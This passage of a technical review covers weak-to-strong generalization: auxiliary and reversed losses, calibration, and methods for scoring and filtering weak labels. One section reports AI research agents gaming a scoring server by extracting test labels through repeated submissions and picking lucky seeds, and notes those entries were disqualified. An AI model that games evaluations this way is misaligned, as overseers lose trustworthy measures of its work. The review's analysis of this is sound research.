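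*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another option, which is to reverse the cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy penalises the student for giving a low probability to any answer that has some probability under the supervisor. The reversed version swaps the two distributions, so it penalises the student for giving a high probability to answers that have a low probability under the supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues reason that a weak supervisor's confident answers are worth learning, but that the small probabilities it gives to other answers are often noise.

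This table uses the formulas to show how strongly each loss pulls a student towards the supervisor when the weak label is 0.3, α is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.5. The pull is the slope of the loss with respect to the student's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A positive number means the loss pulls the student towards the supervisor's "no", and a negative number means it pushes the student towards its own "yes".

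| Student's probability for "yes" | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.210 | 0.500 | 0.690 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | −0.315 | −0.025 | 0.165 |
| Product loss | 0.202 | 0.168 | 0.013 |
| Reversed cross-entropy | 0.212 | 0.136 | 0.008 |

Plain training pulls hardest on the student when it disagrees with the label most confidently, which is when the label is most suspect. The auxiliary loss pushes an unsure student strongly towards its own answer and pulls a very confident student's confidence back towards 0.825. The product and reversed losses come closest to deferring to the student when it is confident. They have almost the same effect as plain training on an unsure student and barely change a very confident one.

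Both losses, however, always pull the student towards the supervisor's class. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor's label is "no", the student will slowly lose its "yes" unless what it learns from other items keeps it there. The reversed loss, too, can create confidence. It pushes probabilities to the extremes because its value on any one item is lowest when the student is completely certain of the supervisor's answer.

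In early tests on two language tasks, the product loss consistently beat plain training but did much worse than the auxiliary loss. Burns and colleagues also tried simpler losses that push the student's probability away from 0.5. These looked useful when the researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen model, but were generally worse than the auxiliary loss in full training.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason why making a student more confident could make it more accurate. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, they prove a version of the misfit inequality that needs neither convexity nor realizability but has an extra error term. The student is sure to beat its supervisor only when that term is smaller than the misfit. Under cross-entropy, their analysis suggests that the student is more likely to gain when its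 predictions have low *entropy*, meaning they are close to 0 or 1. This supports training the student to make confident predictions, but the analysis, like the earlier misfit theorems, concerns only average error.

### What the loss achieved

On the 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the auxiliary loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80, and many datasets came close to full recovery. For smaller students, the auxiliary loss was slightly worse than plain training. It had little effect or was harmful on some datasets, including ones where larger models did worse even when Burns and colleagues trained them on ground truth.

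The change in agreement is the more relevant result for finding wrong labels. The loss significantly reduced agreement between student and supervisor, mostly on items where the supervisor was wrong. If the student had simply disagreed more often overall, it would have rejected right and wrong labels alike. In a few of the most successful settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. With two classes, this happens exactly when the student rejects more than half of the supervisor's wrong labels, so flagging disagreements in those settings would have had a recall above 50%.

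The auxiliary loss also made the stopping point matter less. When the gap between the models was large, stopping training at the point that scored best on ground truth, instead of the point that scored best on weak labels, raised PGR by about 15 percentage points under plain training but only about 5 with the auxiliary loss.

The loss helped less in later experiments with smaller models. When Yao and colleagues added it to GPT-2 models trained on a dataset of harmless and harmful chat responses, accuracy rose only slightly. They had set α to 0.2 because they used small batches and wanted to limit the instability that the loss causes within a batch. At that setting, when the student and supervisor disagree, the target rarely favors the student's answer, because the supervisor must have given that answer a probability of at least 0.375. If the student answers "yes" and the supervisor gave "yes"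 a probability of 0.3, the target is 0.44, so the student is still trained toward "no". Their result is therefore weak evidence about the stronger setting that worked for Burns and colleagues.

Yao and colleagues got more consistent gains by reversing the loss. Reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is closely related to cross-entropy, produced a better student than the ordinary version in all 12 combinations of GPT-2 models and datasets. Reversed cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of them. With Pythia models, reversed losses did better in only 7 of 12 settings. Yao and colleagues think this is because Pythia supervisors gave cleaner labels, which left less noise for the reversed loss to filter out.

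Lang and colleagues used the same 14-billion-parameter student throughout their experiments, so these losses can be compared directly. CosmosQA, the third dataset, tests commonsense understanding of short passages. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 as supervisor** | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Plain training | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
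| Product loss | 81.6 | 61.0 | 73.4 |
| Reversed KL divergence | 78.5 | 66.3 | 74.1 |
| **Qwen-1.8B as supervisor** | 83.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Plain training | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 89.5 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| Product loss | 89.4 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| Reversed KL divergence | 88.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| **Student trained on ground truth** | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the auxiliary loss raised the student's accuracy by 4.3 points on SciQ but lowered it by 3.7 on BoolQ. Neither the supervisor's accuracy nor the student's potential explains the difference, because the weak labels were almost equally accurate on the two datasets and the same large model could reach about 90% or more on both with good labels. A plausible explanation is how accurate the student's own answers were when the loss began to reinforce them. Plain training took the student 13 points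 above its supervisor on SciQ but only one point above it on BoolQ. Reinforcing answers that are barely better than the weak labels can entrench mistakes as easily as correct answers. With the better supervisor, the loss helped on BoolQ too.

These accuracies also constrain how reliably disagreement flags wrong labels. On SciQ, with GPT-2 labels and the auxiliary loss, the student is so much more accurate than the supervisor that at least 66% of disputed labels must be wrong, regardless of how their errors overlap. After plain training, the minimum is 61%. On BoolQ, the auxiliary loss left the student less accurate than the supervisor, so more than half of the disputed labels must be right. A developer who saw only the weak labels and the student's confident answers would have no obvious way to tell whether most disputed labels were wrong, as on SciQ, or right, as on BoolQ.

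The auxiliary loss can also keep the student from learning things it should learn from the weak labels. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes experiments in which a weaker model taught GPT-4o-mini a style of answering. The researchers could not change GPT-4o-mini's loss function, so they imitated the auxiliary loss by giving each training question two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model. Accuracy improved, but the student picked up less of the style. Training a model on its own answers preserves its existing behaviour, whether the weak label is a mistake or a correct instruction that the model does not yet follow.

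### Equally many mistakes, in different places

Students may copy some kinds of error much more readily than others. Burns and colleagues tested this by keeping the accuracy of the weak labels fixed and changing which labels were wrong.

In the simplest test, the researchers trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's internal representations of SciQ questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features, and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. After training on the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right. The researchers then replaced these labels with ground-truth labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate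 than its labels, because random flips have no pattern to learn and largely cancel out.

A third version combined the two by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was roughly as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. If we flagged the labels it disagreed with, we would expect to catch most of the random flips and miss most of the supervisor's real mistakes.

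Random flips also show why confidence is hard to interpret after plain training, when it estimates what the weak label will be. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped at random. The best-fitting student gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 on every item, because that is how often the label matches it. The student's answers then disagree with the labels on exactly the items that are mislabeled. But its confidence is the same on every item, so it can't be used to rank the flags, and its calibration error is 0.3 because the student is always right. When errors are easy to imitate, the student can instead be nearly certain of a wrong answer.

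On the full language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared the real supervisor with five artificial ones of the same accuracy. They started from ground truth and flipped labels in one of five places:

- random items
- the items with the longest prompts
- the items with the shortest prompts
- the items on which a strong model trained on ground truth was least confident
- the items on which that model was most confidently right

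Students' results varied widely between these sets of labels. With the real supervisor, the student often improved at first, then learned the supervisor's errors. The auxiliary loss reduced this decline. When the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, the student overfitted much faster, since prompt length is easy to detect. With other kinds of error, such as random ones, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

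The last two items on the list put the errors at opposite ends of the strong model's confidence. If we had that model, its confidence would be useless for finding wrong labels that were all on the items where it is least sure, because any confident disagreement would be the model's own mistake. Its confidence would be close to ideal if the wrong labels were on items where it is confidently right, because ranking disagreements by confidence would put nearly all of them at the top. We can't tell which case is closer to reality just from knowing that a supervisor is 70% accurate. Human labellers' errors often follow patterns too, so random flips are an easier test than real errors would be.

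Burns and colleagues also made imitation as easy as possible by ending each question with the supervisor's answer, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match every weak label by repeating that opinion. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 under plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the auxiliary loss. The 0.046 average has an uncertainty of 0.108, so it is hard to distinguish from zero, although the loss did recover a meaningful part of the gap on several tasks. A future model that can predict its supervisor's opinion without seeing it in the prompt might behave similarly.

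### Calibration after training on weak labels

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what plain training does to calibration. They prove that a student's calibration error cannot differ from its supervisor's by more than an amount that depends on how closely the student matches the weak labels. For two classes, in terms of expected calibration error, the limit is

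√(1 − exp(−d))

where d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weak labels and the student's predictions. As d approaches zero, the student inherits the supervisor's calibration error. At larger values the limit is loose. A d of 0.01, which is about the divergence between probabilities of 0.70 and 0.63, still allows the two calibration errors to differ by 0.10.

Experiments with small GPT-2 and Pythia models used a harmlessness dataset, with 4,000 examples for each stage. Larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. As the supervisor's size increased, the student's calibration error fell and then rose. A larger student may therefore copy fewer mistakes but still give less accurate estimates of how likely it is to be right.

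As the students trained for more epochs, their calibration error and accuracy both fell toward their supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 model eventually became less accurate than the smallest one, which had supervised it and was right 90.95% of the time. Calibration error is therefore a poor way to decide whether a student is ready to check labels. A student that perfectly copied a well-calibrated supervisor would also be well calibrated, but it would never disagree with the supervisor's labels.

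Calibration and ranking can also change independently. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) examines language models that train repeatedly on their own answers. This resembles the part of the auxiliary loss that uses the student's predictions, but without a weak supervisor. One remedy was a *focal loss*, which gives less weight to examples the model already finds easy. The model trained this way had an expected calibration error of 0.147 before recalibration, compared with 0.090 for standard training. Rescaling its probabilities, without using any labels, reduced the error to 0.094. The rescaled confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the confidence from standard training did, with an AUC of 0.750 against 0.699.

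The model with the worse initial calibration was therefore better at ranking answers. Similarly, even if the auxiliary loss makes a student overconfident, its ranking may still be good. Burns and colleagues support the loss with results on accuracy and agreement, which don't show how well the student's confidence ranks the disputed items. A direct test would compare the student's ranking of those items with and without the loss.

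### When to read the confidence

If training on weak labels gradually teaches the student to predict those labels, it is safest to check them against the model's predictions from before training. Burns and colleagues found that this can work for very capable models. On seven language tasks, most of their models did poorly when given only a prompt, but the largest did well enough that a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with full training on many tasks. On chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any training on the puzzles. In those cases, the untrained model's answers would have been a better check on the labels than the student's.

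This only helps if a prompt can draw out the model's knowledge. Burns and colleagues got worse results when they filled the prompt with weakly labelled examples than with correctly labelled ones, so it would help to use a few expert-labelled examples there. A smaller model, or one that needs training to understand the task at all, may not give useful predictions beforehand.

For such a model, the next best time is early in training, after it has learned the task and before it has learned the supervisor's mistakes. That time is hard to identify because the weak labels don't reveal it, and in some experiments the decline began within the first epoch. An expert could check a random sample of items and compare the student's accuracy on them at several points in training. A hundred checked items would be enough to detect a large drop but would usually miss a drop of two or three points.

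It also matters whether the student has already trained on the label being checked. One precaution is to divide the data into, say, five parts, or *folds*, train on four, and read the student's answers on the fifth. Doing this once for each fold gives every item an answer from a student that hasn't trained on its label. A method that takes less compute is to record the student's answers to each batch during the first epoch, just before training on that batch. The earliest items would get answers from a barely trained student, so it would help to repeat the run with the data in a different order.

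Held-out answers protect against memorised labels, so they work well for finding random errors but much less well for finding systematic ones. Burns and colleagues measured the high agreement on test items that the students had not trained on, so those students had carried the supervisor's mistakes over to new questions. More folds would not have helped, because every fold would contain the same pattern. Where a base model can already answer the questions, comparing its answers with the trained student's could expose some of this copying. If the base model confidently rejected a weak label that the student later accepted, the item is worth an expert's attention, even though the student and supervisor now agree.

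## Experiments that score each weak label before it is used

Several research groups have scored every weak label before training the student, then discarded the low-scoring labels, replaced them or reduced their weight. The scores differ in whether they use the supervisor's uncertainty or the student's, and in how many correct answers someone must supply first.

Most of this work reports the student's accuracy after training on the filtered labels, which is only indirect evidence that the score found the wrong ones. The student can also improve because the filter left it better items to learn from, or because building the filter gave the model extra correct answers to train on. Both happen in the experiments below. Only some researchers measure detection directly, by comparing each label's score with ground truth.

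### The supervisor's own confidence

The easiest score to get is the supervisor's confidence in its own label, which needs no ground truth. Burns and colleagues trained students only on the labels their supervisor was most confident in, but this helped only when the weak labels were about 60% accurate. A plausible reason is that the supervisor's most confident labels are mostly on easy items, so the filter removes hard items along with errors. Losing hard items may be worthwhile when 40% of the labels are wrong, but with better labels there are fewer errors to remove.

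*Trust Functions* uses the same idea as a baseline. Students train either on randomly chosen weak labels or on an equal number with the highest supervisor confidence. On general-knowledge questions, choosing by confidence changed the student's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in any of eight model pairs. On maths problems, with Gemma3-1B supervising Llama3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy. The student scored 45.8% before training, 43.0% after training on random weak labels and 41.3% after training on the confident ones. Confidence was more useful when the researchers put five demonstrations in the supervisor's prompt before measuring it. That raised one 13-billion-parameter student from 75.1% to 77.9% on general knowledge. Labelling five examples takes very little work, so there is little reason to leave them out.

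Another way to measure the supervisor's confidence is to ask it the same question several times. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) reorder the answer options or have GPT-4o paraphrase the question, then measure how much the supervisor's answers vary. They train the student on the half of the questions with the most consistent answers. This student beat one trained on the same amount of unfiltered data in 15 of 16 combinations of models and datasets.

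The largest gains were on a dataset of everyday moral judgements. The Llama2-7B supervisor was 79% accurate, and its Llama3-8B student scored 60.5% after plain training and 80.4% after filtering. So filtering can help even when labels are well above 60% accurate, although a student that falls 18 points below its supervisor is a poor baseline. Gains on other datasets were mostly below three points. Guo and Yang also compare their scores with ground truth on two datasets and report that the scores indicate label quality. But a supervisor with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer however the question is worded, so the wrong label will still score as reliable.

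Even a score that perfectly separated correct labels from incorrect ones would not show which labels are most useful for training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) assume that each item contains an easy pattern that both models can use, a hard pattern that only the student can use, or both patterns. The supervisor labels items with the easy pattern reliably, but its labels on items with only the hard pattern are too noisy to learn from. The student therefore has to learn the hard pattern from *overlap* items, which contain both patterns. The share of overlap items is the *overlap density*.

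To find overlap items, Shin and colleagues first set aside the items on which the supervisor has low confidence, treating them as containing only the hard pattern. They then look for the remaining items most similar to those. In a synthetic experiment, adding overlap items barely changed the supervisor's accuracy but greatly improved the student's. Labels that are equally likely to be correct can therefore differ a lot in how much they improve the student.

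### How far the student is from the label

Research on noisy labels often uses the *small-loss trick*, which ranks labels by how badly they fit the current model's predictions and, if 20% of labels are wrong, drops the worst-fitting 20%. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, object that the error rate is rarely known in weak-to-strong training. They also found that existing methods produced estimates far from the observed rate, because those methods assume that models or items err independently.

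Liu and Alahi use a simpler rule for image recognition. Several AlexNet classifiers, each specialising in some of the classes, supervise a much stronger vision model. A label is kept only if the specialist and a student trained by it pass a top-three class agreement test, and that student and the general student pass the same test. With eight specialists and this filter, the performance gap recovered on ImageNet was more than 15% better than with a single supervisor. The filter helped in every setting they tried, but they do not report how many of the discarded labels were wrong.

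For each image, the method uses the label from the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's prediction. If an oracle chose the specialist instead, accuracy would rise by more than five points each time the number of specialists doubled. The student's choices achieved about two-thirds of that gain. This is good evidence that a student's predictions can help decide between weak labels, at least when there are many classes and the student is far stronger than its supervisors. The top-three rule is useless on a two-class task because every label is in the top three.

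### Whether the student knows the answer

The P(IK) classifier that Lang and colleagues trained on their 14-billion-parameter student estimates whether the student's own answer is right, without looking at the weak label. They use it as follows:

1. Train the classifier, as Kadavath and colleagues did, on the student's graded answers to questions with known answers. In the main experiments these come from ARC, a set of science questions separate from the target dataset.
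2. Compute P(IK) for each item in the target dataset. If it is above 0.8, replace the weak label with the student's own answer.
3. If it is below 0.8, keep the weak label but smooth it over similar items in the same batch.

The smoothed label is

0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the batch's labels

where items get more weight if the model represents them similarly. The student trains on the resulting labels and on the P(IK) task at the same time.

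The smoothing can move a label by at most 0.1, so it can change the label's class only if the supervisor's probability was between about 0.44 and 0.56. Nearly all the relabelling must therefore come from the P(IK) cut-off.

With GPT-2 as supervisor, the student reached 83.3% on SciQ, 68.6% on BoolQ and 75.1% on CosmosQA. These results were 1.0 to 2.4 points better than the best competing loss on each dataset. The competing losses included the auxiliary confidence loss. With the stronger Qwen-1.8B supervisor, the lead was 1.0 point on SciQ, 0.9 on CosmosQA and less than 0.1 on BoolQ.

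Lang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each one contributed. These are test accuracies in per cent, with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor:

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 |
| Smoothing, no P(IK) | 89.86 | 82.28 | 81.36 |
| P(IK) training on ARC, but weak labels unchanged | 89.98 | 82.56 | 82.27 |
| P(IK) selection, no smoothing | 90.23 | 83.11 | 83.12 |
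| Full method | 90.60 | 83.39 | 83.85 |

In the third row, the student learns to predict P(IK) on ARC but trains on the original weak labels. This alone produces three-quarters of the full method's gain on SciQ, two-thirds on BoolQ and over a third on CosmosQA, so the correct answers from ARC evidently helped the student even when they were not used to choose labels. The difference between the third and fourth rows, which comes closest to isolating the effect of replacing labels, is only 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85 points. Smoothing alone also added 1.8 points on SciQ, although it can hardly have changed the class of many labels.

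The classifier does better when judged directly. After training on ARC, P(IK) had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ, 0.79 on BoolQ and 0.80 on CosmosQA, compared with 0.92, 0.85 and 0.88 when trained on the dataset being tested. It was less reliable on harder tasks. But these figures measure how well P(IK) predicts that the student is right, not that the weak label is wrong. Testing the method as an error detector would mean counting how many of the weak labels it replaced with a different answer were wrong. Lang and colleagues do not report that count.

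### The supervisor's hidden states

*Trust Functions* scores each label without using the student. A small neural network takes the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer and outputs a probability that the answer is right. The method is based on evidence that a model's activations can contain signs of a wrong answer even when the answer itself and the output probabilities do not.

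Training this network requires a dataset with known correct answers. The researchers run the supervisor on that dataset, mark its answers right or wrong, and train the network to predict the marks. They can then apply the network to a different dataset with the same format. For example, a network trained on MATH can score answers to the harder problems in Omni-MATH.

These experiments measure detection directly:

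| Task | Supervisor | AUC | Share of kept labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (five datasets) | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 98% |
| Omni-MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 69% |
| MATH | Gemma3-1B | 0.84 | 95% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 95% |

The AUCs behind the general-knowledge average vary widely, from 0.76 on SocialIQA and 0.85 on SciQ to above 0.99 on both parts of ARC and 1.000 on OpenBookQA. Perfect separation is suspicious for a supervisor that answers only 39% of OpenBookQA's test questions correctly. The researchers credit the high average to the size of the training data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. But the training questions usually distributed with MMLU include some from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the network may have trained on the same questions it later scored. The SciQ and SocialIQA figures are probably a better guide to performance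 on new data.

The last column also depends on how many labels the researchers keep. On the general-knowledge datasets, they kept as many labels as the supervisor had got right, up to 2,000, and needed ground truth to set that number. SciQ has 11,679 training questions, and the supervisor's test accuracy of 71% suggests that about 8,300 of its labels were right. If 98% of the 2,000 kept labels were right, about two-thirds of the 9,700 discarded labels were also right. The method is therefore much better for picking clean training data than for finding errors. As a list of suspected errors, the discarded labels would have a precision of about 34%, barely better than the 29% from choosing at random. An expert looking for mistakes would do better to start with the lowest scores, but the published figures don't show how many of those labels are wrong.

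The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of students trained on the same number of items, chosen in different ways. The students in the last column trained on correct labels instead of weak ones.

| Supervisor, student and task | Random weak labels | Supervisor's confidence | Trust function | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
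| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B, AIME maths | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Gemma3-1B, Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B, chess | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B, chess | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In five of the six rows, the trust function comes close to ground truth or beats it. The exception is chess with the OLMo2 models, where it recovers only a small part of the gap.

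The Qwen3 chess result shows why a student's accuracy is a poor measure of detection. A filter that only removes wrong labels should not beat a full set of correct ones. The researchers therefore kept the puzzles that the trust function had chosen but gave them the answer key's labels. The student scored 43.6%, compared with 39.9% for correct labels on randomly chosen puzzles. Both sets had correct labels, so the 3.7-point gain came from the choice of puzzles. The chosen puzzles were easier than average, but that does not fully explain the gain. Matching their difficulty with randomly chosen puzzles and weak labels helped the smaller students but not the larger ones.

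Switching to the answer key changed only 4.7% of the labels and lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 43.6%. Some of the replaced labels were not really mistakes. When the researchers checked such moves with the chess engine Stockfish, it often rated the supervisor's move above the official answer. A score can be right even when it disagrees with the answer key, as with the radioactive decay question in SciQ.

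The preference for easy items matters more on Omni-MATH. Of the 416 labels that the trust function kept for the Qwen3-1.7B supervisor, 239 were on problems from the easiest of five difficulty bands, and about 80% of those were right. The two hardest bands held two-thirds of the problems but supplied only 51 of the kept labels, of which about 10 were right. So when this trust function gave a high score to an answer on a hard problem, the answer was usually wrong, even though 69% of all the kept labels were right.

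A trust function also has to match the format of the task. One trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. The amount of labelled data matters less. On chess, the AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

In practice, a developer would not know how many labels to keep. *Trust Functions* proposes checking a small labelled sample from the target task and choosing the lowest cut-off for which

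observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

stays below a target. Here n is the number of checked labels above the cut-off, and δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate exceeds this bound. With 3,000 checked chess labels, a target of 10% and δ of 0.1, the rule chose a cut-off of 0.895 and kept about 16% of the labels. Their actual error rate was below the target. However, the formula is only valid for a cut-off fixed in advance. After the researchers corrected for having tried 3,000 cut-offs, the lowest bound was about 15%, so none of the cut-offs met the target.

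### Combining the two models' evidence

Whether to overrule a weak label depends on how likely the student and the supervisor each are to be right. One method from the automated-research study by Wen and colleagues estimates both probabilities for each item. A team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents developed it on chat preferences, where a label marks which of two responses is better. They called it *EM posterior*, after expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating unknown values and refitting a model to those estimates.

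Before any training, the method shows the strong model both responses under several prompt wordings and in both orders. Each time, it records the *margin*, which is the log-probability of A minus that of B. The margins give a prior probability that A is better. The method then estimates how often the supervisor errs on items of this kind, using the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary and whether the two models agree. It combines this error rate with the prior using Bayes' rule. The student trains on the resulting probabilities, and the method uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rate. This cycle runs twice.

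Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.8 that response A is better, but the weak label is B. If the supervisor is right on 90% of similar items, the probability that A is better drops to 0.31, and the method keeps the label. If the supervisor is right on only 60%, the probability is 0.73, and the method overrules the label. When the supervisor is equally accurate whichever response is better, the method overrules the label if the base model's probability against it is higher than the supervisor's accuracy on such items.

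The agents had no labelled examples for estimating that accuracy, so the method fits it to the weak labels and treats the base model's preferences as the truth. If both models prefer longer responses, for instance, their agreement will make the supervisor look reliable on the items where both are wrong.

EM posterior reached a PGR of 0.78, compared with 0.23 for the best of the hand-tuned methods, which included training on confident weak labels.

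Another of the agents' methods reached 0.93 without trying to work out which model is wrong. It searches the strong model's hidden states, without using labels, for a direction that gives opposite answers when the two responses swap places. If that direction's answer agrees with the weak label, the item gets a weight equal to the higher of the two confidences. If they disagree, the weight is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number. This nearly removes disputed items from training, including those the supervisor labeled correctly, and leaves errors that both share at full weight. The method also combines 16 training runs and rewards the student for consistent answers when the responses swap places, so the result can't be attributed to the discounting alone.

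A method the agents called "overlap density" reached 0.75. It differs from Shin and colleagues' method of the same name. The agents' method keeps the half of the labels that best fit the strong model's internal representations, partly by checking whether similar items have the same weak label. This should catch isolated mistakes but not systematic ones.

All of these scores are probably too high, because unlimited access to the scoring server let the agents tune against the test set. Wen and colleagues found agents choosing the luckiest random seeds and using the winning models to train the next ones. Some agents extracted test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, and on coding tasks agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment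 Researchers* (2026) says that the team detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

Tests on other tasks are therefore better evidence. The team tested two of the agents' best methods from chat preferences on maths and code, allowing changes only to their settings. According to Anthropic, the most effective method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained answers, which were much less accurate on code.

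EM posterior brought no clear gain on production preference data with Sonnet 4. Its formula has little effect when the base model's preferences are weak. If the model gives A a probability of 0.52, that preference can outweigh a label of B only where the supervisor is right less than 52% of the time. Almost every weak label then stays the same, and the student trains on much the same data as before. The team had asked the model to choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the best result of 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show how the best method would do in production.

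### Which scores have been checked against ground truth

| Score | What it reads | Correct answers it needs | Direct test of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (Guo and Yang) | Supervisor's repeated answers | None | Scores compared with label accuracy |
| Top-three agreement (Liu and Alahi) | Student's and supervisor's predictions | None to filter labels | Choice of specialist, but not the discarded labels |
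| P(IK) (Lang and colleagues) | Student | Another labelled dataset | AUC for whether the student is right |
| *Trust Functions* | Supervisor's hidden states | A labelled dataset in the same format | AUC for whether the weak label is right |
| EM posterior (Wen and colleagues) | Base model and supervisor | None in the method, but ground-truth scores guided its development | None |

The most detailed detection results come from the supervisor's hidden states, which a developer would not have if the supervisor were a person. The developer could still ask human labellers the same question twice, or use the student's confidence. However, none of these experiments reports how often the weak label is wrong when the student confidently disagrees with it, which is the figure that matters most for the second method.

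## Hard items: whose error is it?

A weak supervisor makes most of its mistakes on hard items, so the labels on those items are the most worth checking. The student is also most likely to be wrong on these items. Whether a confident disagreement points to a bad label depends partly on what makes the item hard.

### Four ways for an item to be hard

An item can be hard for the supervisor but not for the student. A small model may not have learned that sulfur oxides dissolving in rain produce acid rain, while a large model has probably seen this many times in training. The student should be confident on such an item, and if its answer differs from the label, that is good evidence that the label is wrong.

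If an item is hard for the student, the student's confidence should be low, so any disagreement with the supervisor should go to the bottom of the list of suspect labels. The student's confident mistakes do the most damage on items that are easy for the supervisor, because they flag correct labels as errors.

Some items are ambiguous even to experts. If six in ten experts would answer "yes", a student's probability for "yes" should be about 0.6, whichever answer the supervisor chose. A student's probability of 0.95 is not evidence of a labelling error here, because the experts disagree about which answer is wrong.

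Finally, an item can be rare in the data. *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training* (2019) gives the example of a set of dog photographs with many white dogs and very few black ones. An image classifier learns the white dogs early and keeps getting the black dogs wrong, even though their labels are correct. A student should be less confident on unusual items, but it may instead apply the common pattern with full confidence. The same study found that different image networks largely share their hard examples. If language models do too, many items that are hard for the supervisor will also be hard for the student.

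Separate measures of these kinds of difficulty don't always agree. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 pick the easier question in each of many pairs, then turned its choices into difficulty ratings. These ratings matched human difficulty levels and the weak model's confidence fairly well on competition maths, but poorly on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, but the extra text can make a question easier for a small model. A claim about "hard items" may therefore not hold under another definition of hard.

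### Training on easy chess puzzles

Chess has an unusually good measure of how hard a problem is for people. Each puzzle on the website Lichess has an Elo rating, which rises when a player fails to solve it. Burns and colleagues trained models only on puzzles rated below a cut-off, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. All the training answers were correct, so the models had no mistakes to copy.

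Averaged over all test puzzles, these students beat the same models without puzzle training, but on the hard puzzles they did about as well or slightly worse. Training on easy puzzles often improved accuracy on puzzles rated up to 1500 or more, well beyond the training range, but lowered it on the hardest ones. The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty here because they describe the whole sequence of moves, while the models only had to find the first. Puzzles that are easy for people can also be hard for models.

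This is close to the best outcome we could hope for with a supervisor that is reliable only on easy items. Even then, the student's disagreements on the hardest puzzles would deserve no more trust than the untrained model's, and its good average score would not show this. The experiment measured accuracy but not confidence, so it does not rule out a worse outcome, where training makes the student more confident on hard puzzles but no more accurate.

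The results on language tasks were more encouraging. For these tasks, Burns and colleagues defined an item's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently got it right when trained on ground truth. Including harder items in the training set generally raised accuracy, but large models trained only on easy items often did well too. However, accuracy was measured on the full test sets, so much of it may come from easy items.

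### Taking a confidence score to harder tasks

A score trained on easy items to predict whether the student is right might still work on hard ones. Lang and colleagues tested this by training their P(IK) classifier on ARC's science questions and applying it to WinoGrande, which tests commonsense reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Both datasets were much harder for the student than ARC, judging by its few-shot accuracy.

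The AUC was at least 0.79 on the easier datasets, but fell to 0.64 on WinoGrande and 0.48 on GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing. Lang and colleagues conclude that P(IK) generalises to a degree across tasks and difficulties, but the GSM8K result doesn't support that.

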